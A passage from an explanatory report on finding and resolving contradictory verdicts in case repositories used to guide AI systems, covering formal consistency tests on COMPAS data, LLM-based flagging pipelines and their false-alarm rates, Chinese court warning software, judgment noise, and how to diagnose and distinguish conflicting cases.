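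Z3 can also find situations in which the repository forces neither verdict. In the table above, a 45-year-old with seven prior offences is undecided because they are older than anyone rated high and have more priors than anyone rated low. Van Woerkom and colleagues used this to fill gaps in a repository. Z3 found an undecided situation, a known rule determined the verdict, the program added the new case, and the cycle repeated. On one artificial dataset, this produced a repository that covered every possible situation without contradictions and had only 19 landmarks. A developer could ask human judges for the verdicts instead of using a known rule, though the process may never end if a dimension such as prior offences has no upper limit.

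### The COMPAS records

COMPAS is a commercial program used in the United States to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica published records of people COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida. Van Woerkom and colleagues turned these records into 5,873 cases with six facts each: age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, days in jail, and days in custody. They used whether the person reoffended within two years in place of a verdict.

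Only 8.1% of the cases were consistent. A few of the 88 landmarks accounted for most of the contradictions. One was the case of a 23-year-old man with eleven prior offences who did not reoffend, which contradicted the cases of 1,765 people who did. Another was the case of a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who reoffended, which contradicted 2,296 cases in which the person did not.

Nobody decided these outcomes, so the inconsistency was not a judge's. A person does not refrain from crime because someone with a worse record did. To check this explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the cases to age and prior offences, which gave a consistency of 4.2%. They then replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule, which predicts reoffending for people aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Consistency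 rose to 100%, with six landmarks. The test is therefore much more informative about judgments than about events. A developer who stored users' later satisfaction instead of verdicts would probably also get a low percentage, and would learn little from it about the judges.

The scores that COMPAS produces are closer to verdicts. The same team tested them in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024). The program's developers say it calculates risk with regression models, which are essentially weighted sums. A weighted sum should pass the test perfectly, because making any fact more serious can only raise the score. Van Woerkom's thesis contains a proof of this for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression.

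The team used five facts about each person and found that the scores were between 0% and 14% consistent, depending on the type of risk, the format of the score and the method of ordering the facts. Van Woerkom later repeated the analysis with a fuller dataset, which had between 8 and 13 facts for each type of risk, and the raw scores were still 0% consistent. Raw scores are a severe test because they lie on a continuous scale and even the smallest reversal counts. Even so, 0% consistency needs an explanation when the program supposedly adds up weighted facts.

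The most likely explanation is that the records lack some of the facts that COMPAS used. Suppose a 30-year-old with one prior offence scores 5, and a 25-year-old with two scores 4. This looks like a contradiction. But COMPAS also takes drug problems into account, which the public records omit. If the older person's drug problem was much worse, the scores may be consistent. A missing factor can produce the same result as a contradictory judge, so anyone reviewing a reported contradiction should first check what the entry leaves out.

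COMPAS also recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, based mainly on its own risk scores, so the researchers had nearly all the inputs for this output. With raw scores as inputs, 84% of the recommendations were consistent (81% in the thesis). With decile scores, which rank a person from 1 to 10 within a comparison group, 100% were consistent.

This increase should have been impossible, because converting raw scores to deciles is a form of binning, which cannot raise consistency. Van Woerkom and colleagues found pairs of people whose scores changed order in the conversion. For example, one man's raw score of 0.11 became an 8, while another's 0.14 became a 7. They reported this as an error in the dataset. In the thesis, van Woerkom attributes it to the use of several comparison groups, which the records do not identify, and shows how to recover part of the missing information. Anyone who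 compared decile scores across those groups was comparing numbers with different meanings, and hardly anybody had noticed this in years of argument over the dataset.

### Who chooses the factors and their direction

The tests are exact only after someone has decided which facts count and which verdict each one favours. These choices can change the result greatly. For the supervision levels, the 100% figure came from directions the researchers set by hand. When they used a linear regression to set the directions, the consistency of the same records fell to 22%. The regression must have set at least one of the three risk scores to favour less supervision.

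Other datasets are just as sensitive. For records about customers leaving a fictional telephone company, van Woerkom and colleagues found 59.2% consistency when they set directions from simple correlations and 95.6% when they used logistic regression. They consider regression the better method, but it also raised the number of landmarks, cases whose verdict no other case forces, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010. This left less opportunity for contradiction. A repository that recorded so many details that no two cases were comparable would be 100% consistent and would give no guidance on new cases. A consistency percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of pairs the test could compare.

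Setting directions from the verdicts is also somewhat circular when the aim is to check them. If the crowd often made the same mistake about minors, a regression could show a minor's involvement as favouring the wrong answer, and the test would then flag the correct verdicts as contradictory. It seems safer to have experts set the directions before anyone runs the test. The workshops run by Feng and colleagues would have been a good time to do this, since the experts were already discussing which facts had swayed them.

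Both models also assume that a factor favours the same verdict whatever else is true. Van Woerkom and colleagues borrow a counterexample from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor: rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. An assistant's cases can easily have this structure. A near deadline usually favours sending the user to a lawyer, but if the user says no lawyer is available before the deadline, it may favour telling them at once what to file.

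The effect on the test can be large. One of the artificial datasets concerns a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. If the spouse is an in-patient, the hospital must be less than a certain distance away, and if the spouse is an out-patient, it must be at least that far. The test rated the cases only 71.1% consistent with one method of setting directions and 48.5% with the other, even though a fixed rule determined every verdict. The methods differed only in how they treated distance, which has no fixed direction. In a smaller version of the dataset, one refusal contradicted every approval.

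The remedy for a known interaction is to record the combination as its own factor. For example, "the hospital is at the right distance for this type of patient" always favours paying the benefit, and "deadline near and no lawyer available" could always favour a specific answer. But this works only for interactions that somebody has noticed. The program will report the others as contradictions, and a reviewer who trusts the report may withdraw a correct verdict.

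## Finding contradictions in cases written in ordinary language

Most AI cases are written in prose, and a user's question may run to several paragraphs. Nothing in the text marks which facts favour which verdict, but the formal tests need a list of factors for every case. In a large repository, language models have to do most of the reading, so that people review only the pairs of cases that seem to contradict each other.

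### From prose to flagged pairs

A working pipeline has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each case's description, leaving out the verdict. Otherwise two identical situations with opposite verdicts would get different embeddings, and the search might miss them.
2. Retrieve each case's nearest neighbours, for example the nearest 15.
3. Have a language model either list the factors in each case or read two cases together and judge whether any difference between them could justify different verdicts.
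4. Flag the pairs whose verdicts are opposite and whose differences don't seem to justify it.
5. Send the flagged pairs to people, with both texts and the model's explanation.

In the third step, listing factors takes less work. A repository of 10,000 cases needs 10,000 readings, and a program can then run the formal tests on every pair, including pairs that the search would miss. But extraction errors add up. If a model gets each factor right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 factors right in only 36% of cases, and in both cases for only 13% of pairs. These errors will produce some false contradictions and hide some real ones.

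Having a model read two cases together takes more calls but doesn't require an agreed list of factors. This may also reveal a fact that nobody thought to list, such as no lawyer being available before the deadline.

With either method, a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a test in which three models matched corresponding elements in different formal versions of a legal provision, five times each. Only Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent matches on all three provisions tested, and GPT-5.4's matches varied on Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on contracts in which Gemini 3.5 Flash labeled identical requests differently in 6 of 90 comparisons under one condition and 9 of 90 under another.

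Repeating a question exposes errors that appear in only some of the model's responses, but not errors it makes every time. Gemini answered each of 30 questions about the contracts twelve times. Its answer never changed on 25 of them, and four of those 25 answers were wrong.

### How many of the flags are right

Ten thousand cases make 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. If each case is compared only with its 15 nearest neighbours, at most 150,000 comparisons remain, and fewer when two cases are each other's neighbours.

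Suppose 1% of these pairs conflict, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Truly conflict | Don't conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 1,500 | 148,500 | 150,000 |
| Pairs flagged | 1,350 | 7,425 | 8,775 |

Only 1,350 of the 8,775 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but pairs that don't conflict are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags. One reviewer spending five minutes on each flag would need more than 18 working weeks, mostly for false alarms. Without retrieval, the detector would wrongly flag 5% of nearly 50 million pairs, or about 2.5 million, which is too many to review.

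The next table shows what happens if the developer changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,775 | 15% |
| Catch every conflict | 8,925 | 17% |
| First discard pairs with the same verdict (assumed to be half) | 5,025 | 27% |
| Cut the false-alarm rate to 1% | 2,835 | 48% |
| Check every flag again, with the same error rates | 1,586 | 77% |

Reducing false alarms helps reviewers far more than improving the catch rate. Discarding pairs with the same verdict takes almost no effort if the verdicts come from a fixed list, such as a specific answer or a referral. The last row is optimistic because it is calculated as if the second check's errors were independent of the first's. A model that misread a pair once may well misread it again, so the second check should use a different model, or at least a different question.

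### A measurement on Supreme Court rulings

Few studies measure how well language models find contradictory judgments. The most useful is *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026), which aimed to identify statements of US law that a later ruling had overturned. A model turned expert summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases into short, general claims about the law, without names or dates. After filtering, 7,583 claims remained, which make more than 25 million pairs.

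They first tried a small, older model trained to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. It did so badly on legal claims that they discarded its output. They then measured the similarity of every pair of embeddings and kept 199,203 pairs with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.95. They gave these pairs and the case summaries to a language model, Gemma 3 27B, which flagged 1,946 of the pairs (0.98%) as contradictions.

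It is hard to say how many of these flags were right. When Putta and colleagues ran the same check on 500 human-reviewed claims that should have contained no contradictions, the model flagged 4.5% of the pairs. This is close to the 5% assumed above, but the false-alarm rate in the main run must have been lower, because 4.5% would have produced nearly 9,000 flags. A likely reason for the higher rate among the reviewed claims is that 177 of them were deliberately false statements of law, some of which probably did contradict true ones.

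The flags then went through two more filters. The model looked at the dates of both rulings and was told to prefer a reading that made them consistent, and a program checked that the later case had a suitable outcome on record, such as "reversed". Even so, human annotators accepted only 44 of 59 claims labelled as overruled, compared with about 90% of the other claims. They also rejected claims for unclear wording, so not every rejection means the model had invented a contradiction.

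The strongest current models would probably do better than Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from 2025. But expert summaries of Supreme Court cases are much tidier than the questions people type into a chatbot.

### What retrieval misses

An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. Suppose one user has four days left to appeal an eviction, and another has until Friday to contest a customs seizure. The law is settled and a deadline is near in both cases, so answering one user and referring the other would be a contradiction. But one text is about landlords and rent and the other is about parcels and import duty, so neither is likely to be among the other's 15 nearest neighbours.

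The problem could be worse in a repository built like Feng and colleagues', because a case's nearest neighbours may all be GPT-4's variants of the same question. A developer could reserve some of the 15 places for cases derived from other questions.

The right number of neighbours also varies. When Chen and Zhang used retrieved cases to decide new ones, accuracy levelled off at about three neighbours for one group of users and five for another, but was still improving at ten for a third group. With very few neighbours, sometimes none had the right verdict, so even a perfect selector would have failed. A search for contradictions probably needs more neighbours than a decision does, because a single good precedent is enough to decide a case, but any conflict the search misses stays in the repository.

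Putta and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity window misses some contradictions, but they expect the number to be small. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each band of similarity and chose the window that held 95% of the contradictions in the sample. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the window contains less than 1% of all pairs and they describe no adjustment for the much greater number of pairs at low similarity. If a band of 5 million pairs outside the window had one contradiction per thousand, it would contain 5,000, more than twice as many as the model flagged inside the window.

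Random checks don't easily show how many contradictions the search missed. If a developer examines a random 1,000 of the pairs that the search skipped and finds no contradictions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Among the 49.8 million skipped pairs in the example, that would be about 150,000 contradictions.

Changing what the search compares would be more productive. The claims in *CaseFacts* leave out names and dates, which helps group rulings on the same principle. A model could likewise rewrite the eviction and customs cases as "settled legal question, deadline within a week" before the program computes their embeddings. But the developer should not copy the upper limit of 0.95, because it would exclude two entries with the same facts and opposite verdicts, which have a similarity of 1.

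### Looking for suspect verdicts

Some older methods look for individual verdicts that seem out of place. In 1972 Dennis Wilson proposed deleting any example whose label differs from that of most of its three nearest neighbours, a rule now called nearest-neighbour editing. In the 1990s, researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting old solutions, developed case-base maintenance methods. These remove redundant or harmful cases while trying to preserve the range of problems the case base can solve.

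Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the neighbours with a trained classifier. The classifier estimates the probability of each verdict for cases that were not in its training data. The method then sets a threshold for each verdict, which is the average probability that the classifier gives that verdict in cases labelled with it. If the threshold for referral is 0.7, a case labelled "specific answer" counts as a probable mistake when the classifier gives referral a probability of 0.85. The verifiers that Yao and colleagues tested do much the same with a language model, which needs no training on the repository.

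These methods work well when each item has one right label and most labels are right, as with photographs of cats and dogs. Verdicts on how an assistant should behave often have no single right label. Suppose a repository holds 100 nearly identical cases, and 80 raters chose a specific answer while 20, who care more about caution, chose referral. If the three nearest neighbours are effectively a random draw, a referral is outvoted whenever at least two of them are specific answers, which has a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%.

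Wilson's rule would therefore delete about 18 of the 20 referrals but only about 8 of the 80 specific answers. The minority's share of the verdicts would fall from 20% to about 3%. The result would be the same if the 20 referrals were typing errors, because the method depends only on how rare they are. Confident learning has the same weakness, since a classifier trained mostly on the majority's verdicts gives the minority's verdicts a low probability. In the invented repository, a few expert panel verdicts among thousands from the crowd would look like mistakes just because they are rare.

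The same difficulty affects a Chinese study of criminal sentencing, *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making"). It predicts sentences from 460,486 published judgments and flags actual sentences that are far from the prediction, so it treats the consensus of past judges as the standard. Legal experts examined two of the flagged cases, which is far too few to show how often an unusual sentence is wrong.

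A flag from any of these methods is therefore a reason for someone to look at the case and then work out whether the flag reflects an error or a disagreement. Deleting flagged cases automatically would be a mistake.

Some later work in case-based reasoning keeps contradictory cases instead of deleting them. In *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) call a store "incoherent" if it contains cases with the same features and opposite outcomes. They show that an existing method can go wrong on such a store. Given one homicide case that ended in a guilty verdict and another that ended in acquittal, with innocence as the default, the method predicts guilt even though it has accepted neither precedent. Their revised method tolerates the conflict without requiring anyone to decide first which case was the mistake.

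A better way to protect a minority is to model each deciding body separately. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes one such measure, the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient. To develop it, Wang Yuzhong and colleagues trained a separate model on each Chinese province's judgments, gave all the models the same test cases, and averaged the differences between the predicted sentences. They checked the measure by adding known amounts of bias to the training data and confirming that the coefficient rose with the bias.

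A developer could train one model on the crowd's verdicts and another on the panel's, then run both on every case in the repository. Cases where the models give different verdicts would show where the two bodies conflict, even if they never judged similar cases. Using separate models would also keep the crowd's verdicts from outweighing the panel's.

The accuracy of the models limits this approach. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted models to individual judges and tested them on other judges' cases. Those fitted to Judge 2 worked about as well on Judge 3's cases, with median error rates of 0.24 to 0.27, while those fitted to Judge 16 did not carry over to Judges 1 and 8. Models that err in about a quarter of cases can show that two judges differ in general, but a disagreement between the models over one case is weak evidence of a contradiction.

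### Testing how models behave

A developer can also look for contradictions by changing one detail of a case and comparing the verdicts. The variants in Feng and colleagues' design suit this check. Suppose four variants differ only in the deadline, and the raters choose referral at 3 days, a specific answer at 7, referral at 14 and a specific answer at 30. More time can only strengthen the case for a specific answer, so the verdicts at 7 and 14 days contradict each other. If increasing a detail always favours the same verdict, the verdicts should change at most once along the series. This check needs no embedding and no complete list of factors.

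The same technique works on a model that uses the repository. The tester changes a detail that should make no difference, such as the user's name, and sees whether the verdict changes. Paraphrase tests of moral consistency change only the wording. If a model gives the same specific answer for eight of ten wordings and chooses referral for the other two, 29 of the 45 pairs of answers agree, a consistency of 64%.

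A flip may occur because the stored cases conflict, because the model is sensitive to wording, or because its answers vary from one run to the next. The contract experiment shows why testers need to control for variation between runs. When the researchers changed the amount or order of the output they requested, Gemini's labels changed in 7 and 5 of 90 comparisons, about as often as when they changed nothing. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 4B, changed its label in 15 of 90 comparisons in one of these tests, and nine of those changes were corrections. A tester should therefore repeat the original question several times, then run the whole test without the stored cases. Only flips that disappear without the cases suggest a problem in the repository.

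Disagreement among several models is another sign of conflicting guidance. Zhang and colleagues used it to look for faults in written specifications. Starting from a list of 3,307 values, they had models write questions that set two values against each other, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered each question, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the scores for each value and taking the larger of the two. The models disagreed widely on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 questions.

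Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. All five failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. In some of these scenarios, helping the user broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

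These percentages depend heavily on who does the checking. They come from a majority vote of three evaluator models, with "ambiguous" counted as a failure. When an objection from any one evaluator counted as a failure, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%. Even by that count, at least one model passed in about half of the high-disagreement scenarios. In some, the models gave very different answers and all of them passed, which suggests that the specification was too vague to rule any of them out.

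Cases can also conflict when the models agree with each other. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this contradicts the Model Spec's example of the tobacco company's business plan. The two cases are arguably different, since only the essay would have to defend a false claim about medicine. Either way, a search for disagreement between models would not have found the pair.

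To apply this method to a repository, a developer would give several models the same stored cases and see which new questions the models answer differently. Models also disagree for reasons unrelated to the cases, as these twelve did, so the useful figure is the increase in disagreement when the cases are added.

### Warnings to judges in China

Chinese courts already use software to compare new judgments with old ones. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts had tried to develop an "abnormal judgment warning" for judgments that differ significantly from those in similar cases. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) endorsed such warnings nationally. It also says that AI results are only for reference and that users may stop using the tools at any time. According to CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster,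 a warning would require the judge to explain the difference.

Shanghai's system is the best documented. Jia Yu (贾宇, 2024), writing as president of the city's High People's Court, describes it in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts"). Software breaks court documents into data points, more than 400 for an average judgment, and compares them using narrow rules that judges propose. By June 2024 the courts had built 1,390 models from these proposals and put more than 320 into the system that judges use to handle cases.

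Some of the rules cover consistency between similar cases, for example in sentencing for dangerous driving. Others cover conflicts between connected cases. For example, a criminal court and a civil court may both order repayment of the same loss, or several judgments about one traffic accident may together exceed the compulsory insurance limit. Each judgment can look correct on its own, and a search for similar wording could easily miss the connection.

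The courts also have a procedure for controlling false alarms. A team runs each new rule on its own court's past cases, checks every hit by hand, and adjusts the rule until enough of the hits are right. It then repeats the test across the city. Once the rule is in use, judges who receive a warning must give feedback, and the team revises or withdraws rules that produce too many warnings or seldom help. However, Jia gives no accuracy figures and is not a neutral observer. The court's tender for the next stage, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, specifies software that extracts the elements of a case automatically and lets judges edit them.

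*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) gives a much less favourable account, based on fieldwork and documents. Judges whose drafts depart from earlier rulings must justify the departure to the court's leadership before proceeding, which Luo describes as a presumption against independent reasoning. Court authorities often decide what counts as a similar case, and some judges start from the recommended outcome, then look for precedents to support it. Jia also writes that judges who ignore warnings and make serious errors may face discipline, so in practice they may have limited freedom to disregard the software. In March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, warned that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026).

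An AI case repository could put the same pressure on its raters. A crowd worker who has to defend every departure from earlier verdicts, perhaps without extra pay, can avoid that work by copying them. The number of contradictions would fall, but only because the first verdict on each question had decided all the later ones. To prevent this, a developer can collect the rater's verdict and reason before showing them the conflicting case and asking how the new case differs.

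## Working out why two verdicts conflict, and distinguishing the cases

Before anyone repairs a flagged pair, somebody has to find out why the two verdicts differ. If a rater clicked the wrong button, correcting the entry is enough. If the judges saw a fact that the entries leave out, both verdicts may be right and the entries need more detail. If the judges disagree about how much caution users need, better records won't remove the conflict.

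### Five causes of conflict

The simplest cause is a slip in judging or recording. Suppose raters slip on 5% of easy cases. When one rater decides each case, about 10% of pairs of verdicts contain at least one wrong verdict. When three raters decide each case by majority, a wrong verdict requires at least two slips, and only about 1.4% of pairs contain one. Slips are therefore mainly a problem where one person's answer becomes the verdict.

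Two verdicts may also conflict because a relevant fact is missing from the description. Morello and Ciabattoni's *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* gives an example from American court decisions about whether police had enough suspicion to prolong a traffic stop and look for drugs. One factor in the dataset, "vehicle contents suggest drugs", favours the government. The government won some cases in which this was its only factor, but lost others in which it had this factor and several more.

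These cases contradict each other by the result model's test, and their written descriptions show why. The same factor stood for strong signs in the cases the government won, such as a strong smell of marijuana or white powder visible on the driver, and for weaker signs in the cases it lost, such as a faint odour or syringes. Splitting the factor in two would probably remove the conflict, just as recording the exact number of days can remove conflicts over deadlines. Morello and Ciabattoni add that most of these conflicts may come from jurisdictions categorising cases differently. A repository that combines entries from several teams runs the same risk if each team defines a "near" deadline differently.

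Some verdicts conflict because the case is borderline, with the arguments so evenly balanced that one person might decide differently on another day. Others conflict because the judges have different values. One lawyer may put the risk of bad advice first while another puts the user's need for an answer first, and each would give the same verdict every time. A single round of verdicts can't separate these two causes, because 100 people who each have a 60% chance of choosing an answer will produce about the same count as 60 people who always choose it and 40 who never do.

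Finally, different people may have judged the two cases. Their verdicts can conflict even when nobody has made a slip, the entries are complete and every judge is consistent.

### How consistent people produce contradictory verdicts

In Cases 1 and 2 of the invented repository, the law is settled and the deadline is near, but only the second user has named their state. Suppose everyone is consistent, with 60% of people favouring a specific answer in both cases, 5% favouring one only when the user has named their state, and 35% favouring referral in both. A specific answer then has 60% support in the first case and 65% in the second. A separate, independently drawn panel of five decides each case by majority vote.

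The first panel chooses a specific answer if at least three of its five members favour one. The probability is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

With 0.65 in place of 0.6, the formula gives 0.765, so the second panel chooses referral with probability 0.235. About 16% of such pairs (0.683 × 0.235) would therefore be contradictory, with a specific answer in the weaker case and a referral in the stronger one, even though no individual holds contradictory views.

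| Judges per case | Chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 25 | 5% |

Increasing the panel size helps, but slowly, because both shares are fairly close to half. Feng and colleagues' design is vulnerable to this problem because it assigns the questions to crowd workers at random.

If the same five people judge both cases, and each is consistent, a majority vote cannot produce the contradiction. That would require three votes for a specific answer in the weaker case and three for referral in the stronger one. With only five people, at least one must have cast both votes, which is inconsistent. The argument works for any odd number of judges and any number of cases, provided that everyone votes on every case.

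At five minutes a case, each member of a fixed panel would spend 833 hours judging 10,000 cases. Members would spend less time if different panels handled different seed questions, with all the variants of one seed going to the same panel. This would prevent contradictions among the variants, but not between cases from different seeds.

A fixed panel can also be consistently unrepresentative. In this example, 32% of randomly drawn panels would choose referral in the first case, even though 60% of the public disagrees. If one such panel judged every case, its view would shape the whole repository and no contradiction would reveal it. With separate panels, at least some of the unrepresentative ones would produce conflicting verdicts.

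### Voting on reasons

The guarantee covers only outcomes. A fixed panel of consistent judges can still contradict itself under the reason model if it votes on its reasons one factor at a time.

Suppose three judges consider a question where the law is settled and a deadline is near. The user has named their state, quoted the official notice and listed their earlier filings. All three judges choose a specific answer, but for different reasons.

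| | Reason for a specific answer | Is settled law enough on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Settled law and the named state | No |
| Judge B | Settled law and the quoted notice | No |
| Judge C | Settled law and the earlier filings | No |
| Majority on each factor | Settled law | Yes, according to the entry |

Settled law gets three votes and every other factor gets one, so the entry records settled law as the only reason. In a later case, the law is settled and a deadline is near, but the user has supplied nothing else. All three judges choose referral because of the deadline. Under the reason model, the two cases contradict each other, because each contains the other's winning reason. Yet all three judges agreed throughout that settled law alone does not outweigh a deadline.

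When a group votes separately on connected propositions, the majority views can form a set that no consistent person would hold. This is known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it must accept any combination of individually consistent views, count all judges equally and treat all propositions alike.

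A repository can avoid this contradiction by recording every factor that anyone in the majority relied on. In the example, the reason would then combine settled law with the state, the notice and the filings, and the later case would not contain all of these factors. By the argument about overlapping majorities, two cases could contradict each other under this practice only if some judge in both majorities had given contradictory reasons. However, a longer reason binds fewer later cases.

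### How much judges vary

People who run organisations tend to underestimate how much their experts disagree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein studied this in *Noise* (2021). In a noise audit, many people in the same organisation judge the same cases independently. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman on how one such audit, at an insurance company, measured the variation. The researchers picked two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of those premiums. For example, premiums of $1,000 and $1,760 differ by $760 around an average of $1,380, or 55%.

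That was also the median difference between underwriters in the audit, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43%. In a survey for the book, 828 senior executives said how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and their median answer was 10%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

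These percentages don't carry over directly to a repository, where a verdict is usually a choice between a few options. The equivalent figure is how often two randomly chosen judges disagree. If 60% of judges favour one of two answers, two judges disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Audits also assume that variation is bad. According to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman defined noise as "the variability where you don't want it" and acknowledged that diversity of opinion is welcome in many situations. An insurer wants the same risk to get the same price every time, but the developer of an assistant may want to allow more than one answer to some moral questions.

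Kahneman said that the insurance audit found variation within individuals as well as between them. Measuring the two separately requires asking the same person the same question twice. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *VariErr NLI* to separate annotation errors from label variation, where competent people can reasonably give different judgments. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or left the matter open. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each choice in a sentence.

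At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. One annotator had justified a label on a sentence about Jesuit missionaries by writing that "the speaker does not understand", although the passage had no speaker. All four annotators, including the one who wrote that explanation, later rejected it.

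| | First round | Labels their authors still accepted | Labels most of the other annotators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

When the annotators later reviewed their own labels, they judged that most of the variation was genuine but that 37.6% of the items had at least one wrong label. The rate would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed.

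Some of these "errors" may also be changes of mind. The annotators read each other's explanations before judging their own, so a good argument could have persuaded them to abandon a defensible label. One item paired a statement that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with a second statement that it could cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement as false and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three thought the original explanation made sense. It would be better for a repository to ask its judges again first, then show them the other judges' reasons and ask whether those change their view.

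### Finding the cause of a conflict

A reviewer can work through a flagged pair in three steps.

1. Check the record for mistakes, then ask the same judges again. Wait several weeks, mix the case in with others, and leave out the earlier verdict.
2. Ask new judges from each deciding body to judge both cases, with other questions between them. Give some of them the full text and others only the factors in the entries.
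3. Write the suspected fact into the case that lacks it, remove it from the case that has it, and ask further judges about the new versions.

The first two steps should produce different patterns for different causes.

| Cause | Same judges, asked again | New judges |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Reverse one verdict and keep to the new one | Mostly agree with the corrected verdict |
| Missing fact | Keep their verdicts | Mostly repeat the contradiction when they see the full text, but not when they see only the factors |
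| Borderline case | Often change their answers | Often change their answers too, if asked twice |
| Different values | Keep their verdicts | Are individually consistent, but the two bodies lean in opposite directions |
| Different judges from the same pool | Keep their verdicts | Are individually consistent, and show a similar split on both cases |

Comparing full texts with lists of factors shows where the missing fact is. If only the group reading the user's own words repeats the contradiction, those words contain something that matters to them and that the entry leaves out. If neither group repeats it, the original judges may have assumed something the text doesn't state, such as a local court's habit of refusing late filings, and only they can say what it was.

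The third step tests whether the reviewer has found the right fact. If possible criminal charges explain the referral in Case 2, judges should prefer referral when Case 1 is changed to include possible charges, and a specific answer when Case 2 is changed to remove them. If the verdicts don't change with the fact, the explanation is probably wrong.

Small groups of judges will reveal only large differences. With 25 new judges and a true share of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points. A group that size may be enough to distinguish a panel that mostly refers from a crowd that mostly answers, but not 60% from 65%. Real pairs of verdicts can also conflict for several reasons at once. It makes sense to save the full procedure for cases that contradict many others or that resemble questions users often ask.

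### Adding the missing fact to Case 2

Suppose the panel stands by its referral in Case 2 and points to a line in which the user mentions a police interview. Nobody had recorded this as a factor. The reviewer adds a new factor that favours referral, r3 (possible criminal charges).

| Case | Factors for S | Factors for R | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | r1 | S |
| 2 | s1, s2 | r1, r3 | R |

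Under the result model, the contradiction disappears. It required every factor for referral in Case 2 to be present in Case 1 too, but Case 1 lacks r3, so {r1, r3} ⊆ {r1} is false. Case 2 also binds fewer later decisions. Five factors allow 32 possible situations. Case 2 previously forced referral in the 16 with a near deadline, and it now does so only in the 8 that also have possible charges.

The verdicts still contradict each other under the reason model, because the panel's recorded reason is the deadline alone, and Case 1 had a near deadline too. To resolve this, the panel would have to restate its reason as r3, or as r1 and r3 together. It should do this only if the charges were part of its reasoning. Otherwise the entry would contain an explanation written to satisfy the program.

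Somebody must also reread Case 1 to check whether that user mentioned the police too. If so, r3 would belong in both entries and the contradiction would return. If the text is unclear on this point, the entry should record r3 as unknown, and the two cases could still conflict when applied to a future user.

### When a distinction is legitimate

Courts do something similar when a precedent seems to cover a new dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a court bound by a precedent must either follow it or distinguish it. In its example, a trustee wrongly gives trust property to someone who hasn't paid for it, and a court orders the recipient to return it. In a later dispute, the recipient has also relied on the gift, for instance by using the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep the property without holding that the first decision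 was wrong, because the first recipient had not relied on the gift.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave two conditions for changing an earlier rule in this way. The later court may only narrow the rule, by adding a restriction. The narrowed rule must still support the outcome of the case that introduced the original rule, and of any other case that relied on it.

In Case 1, the crowd's reason amounts to the rule "if the law is settled, give a specific answer". The table shows three ways to change the rule.

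| Changed rule | Narrower? | Still supports Case 1? |
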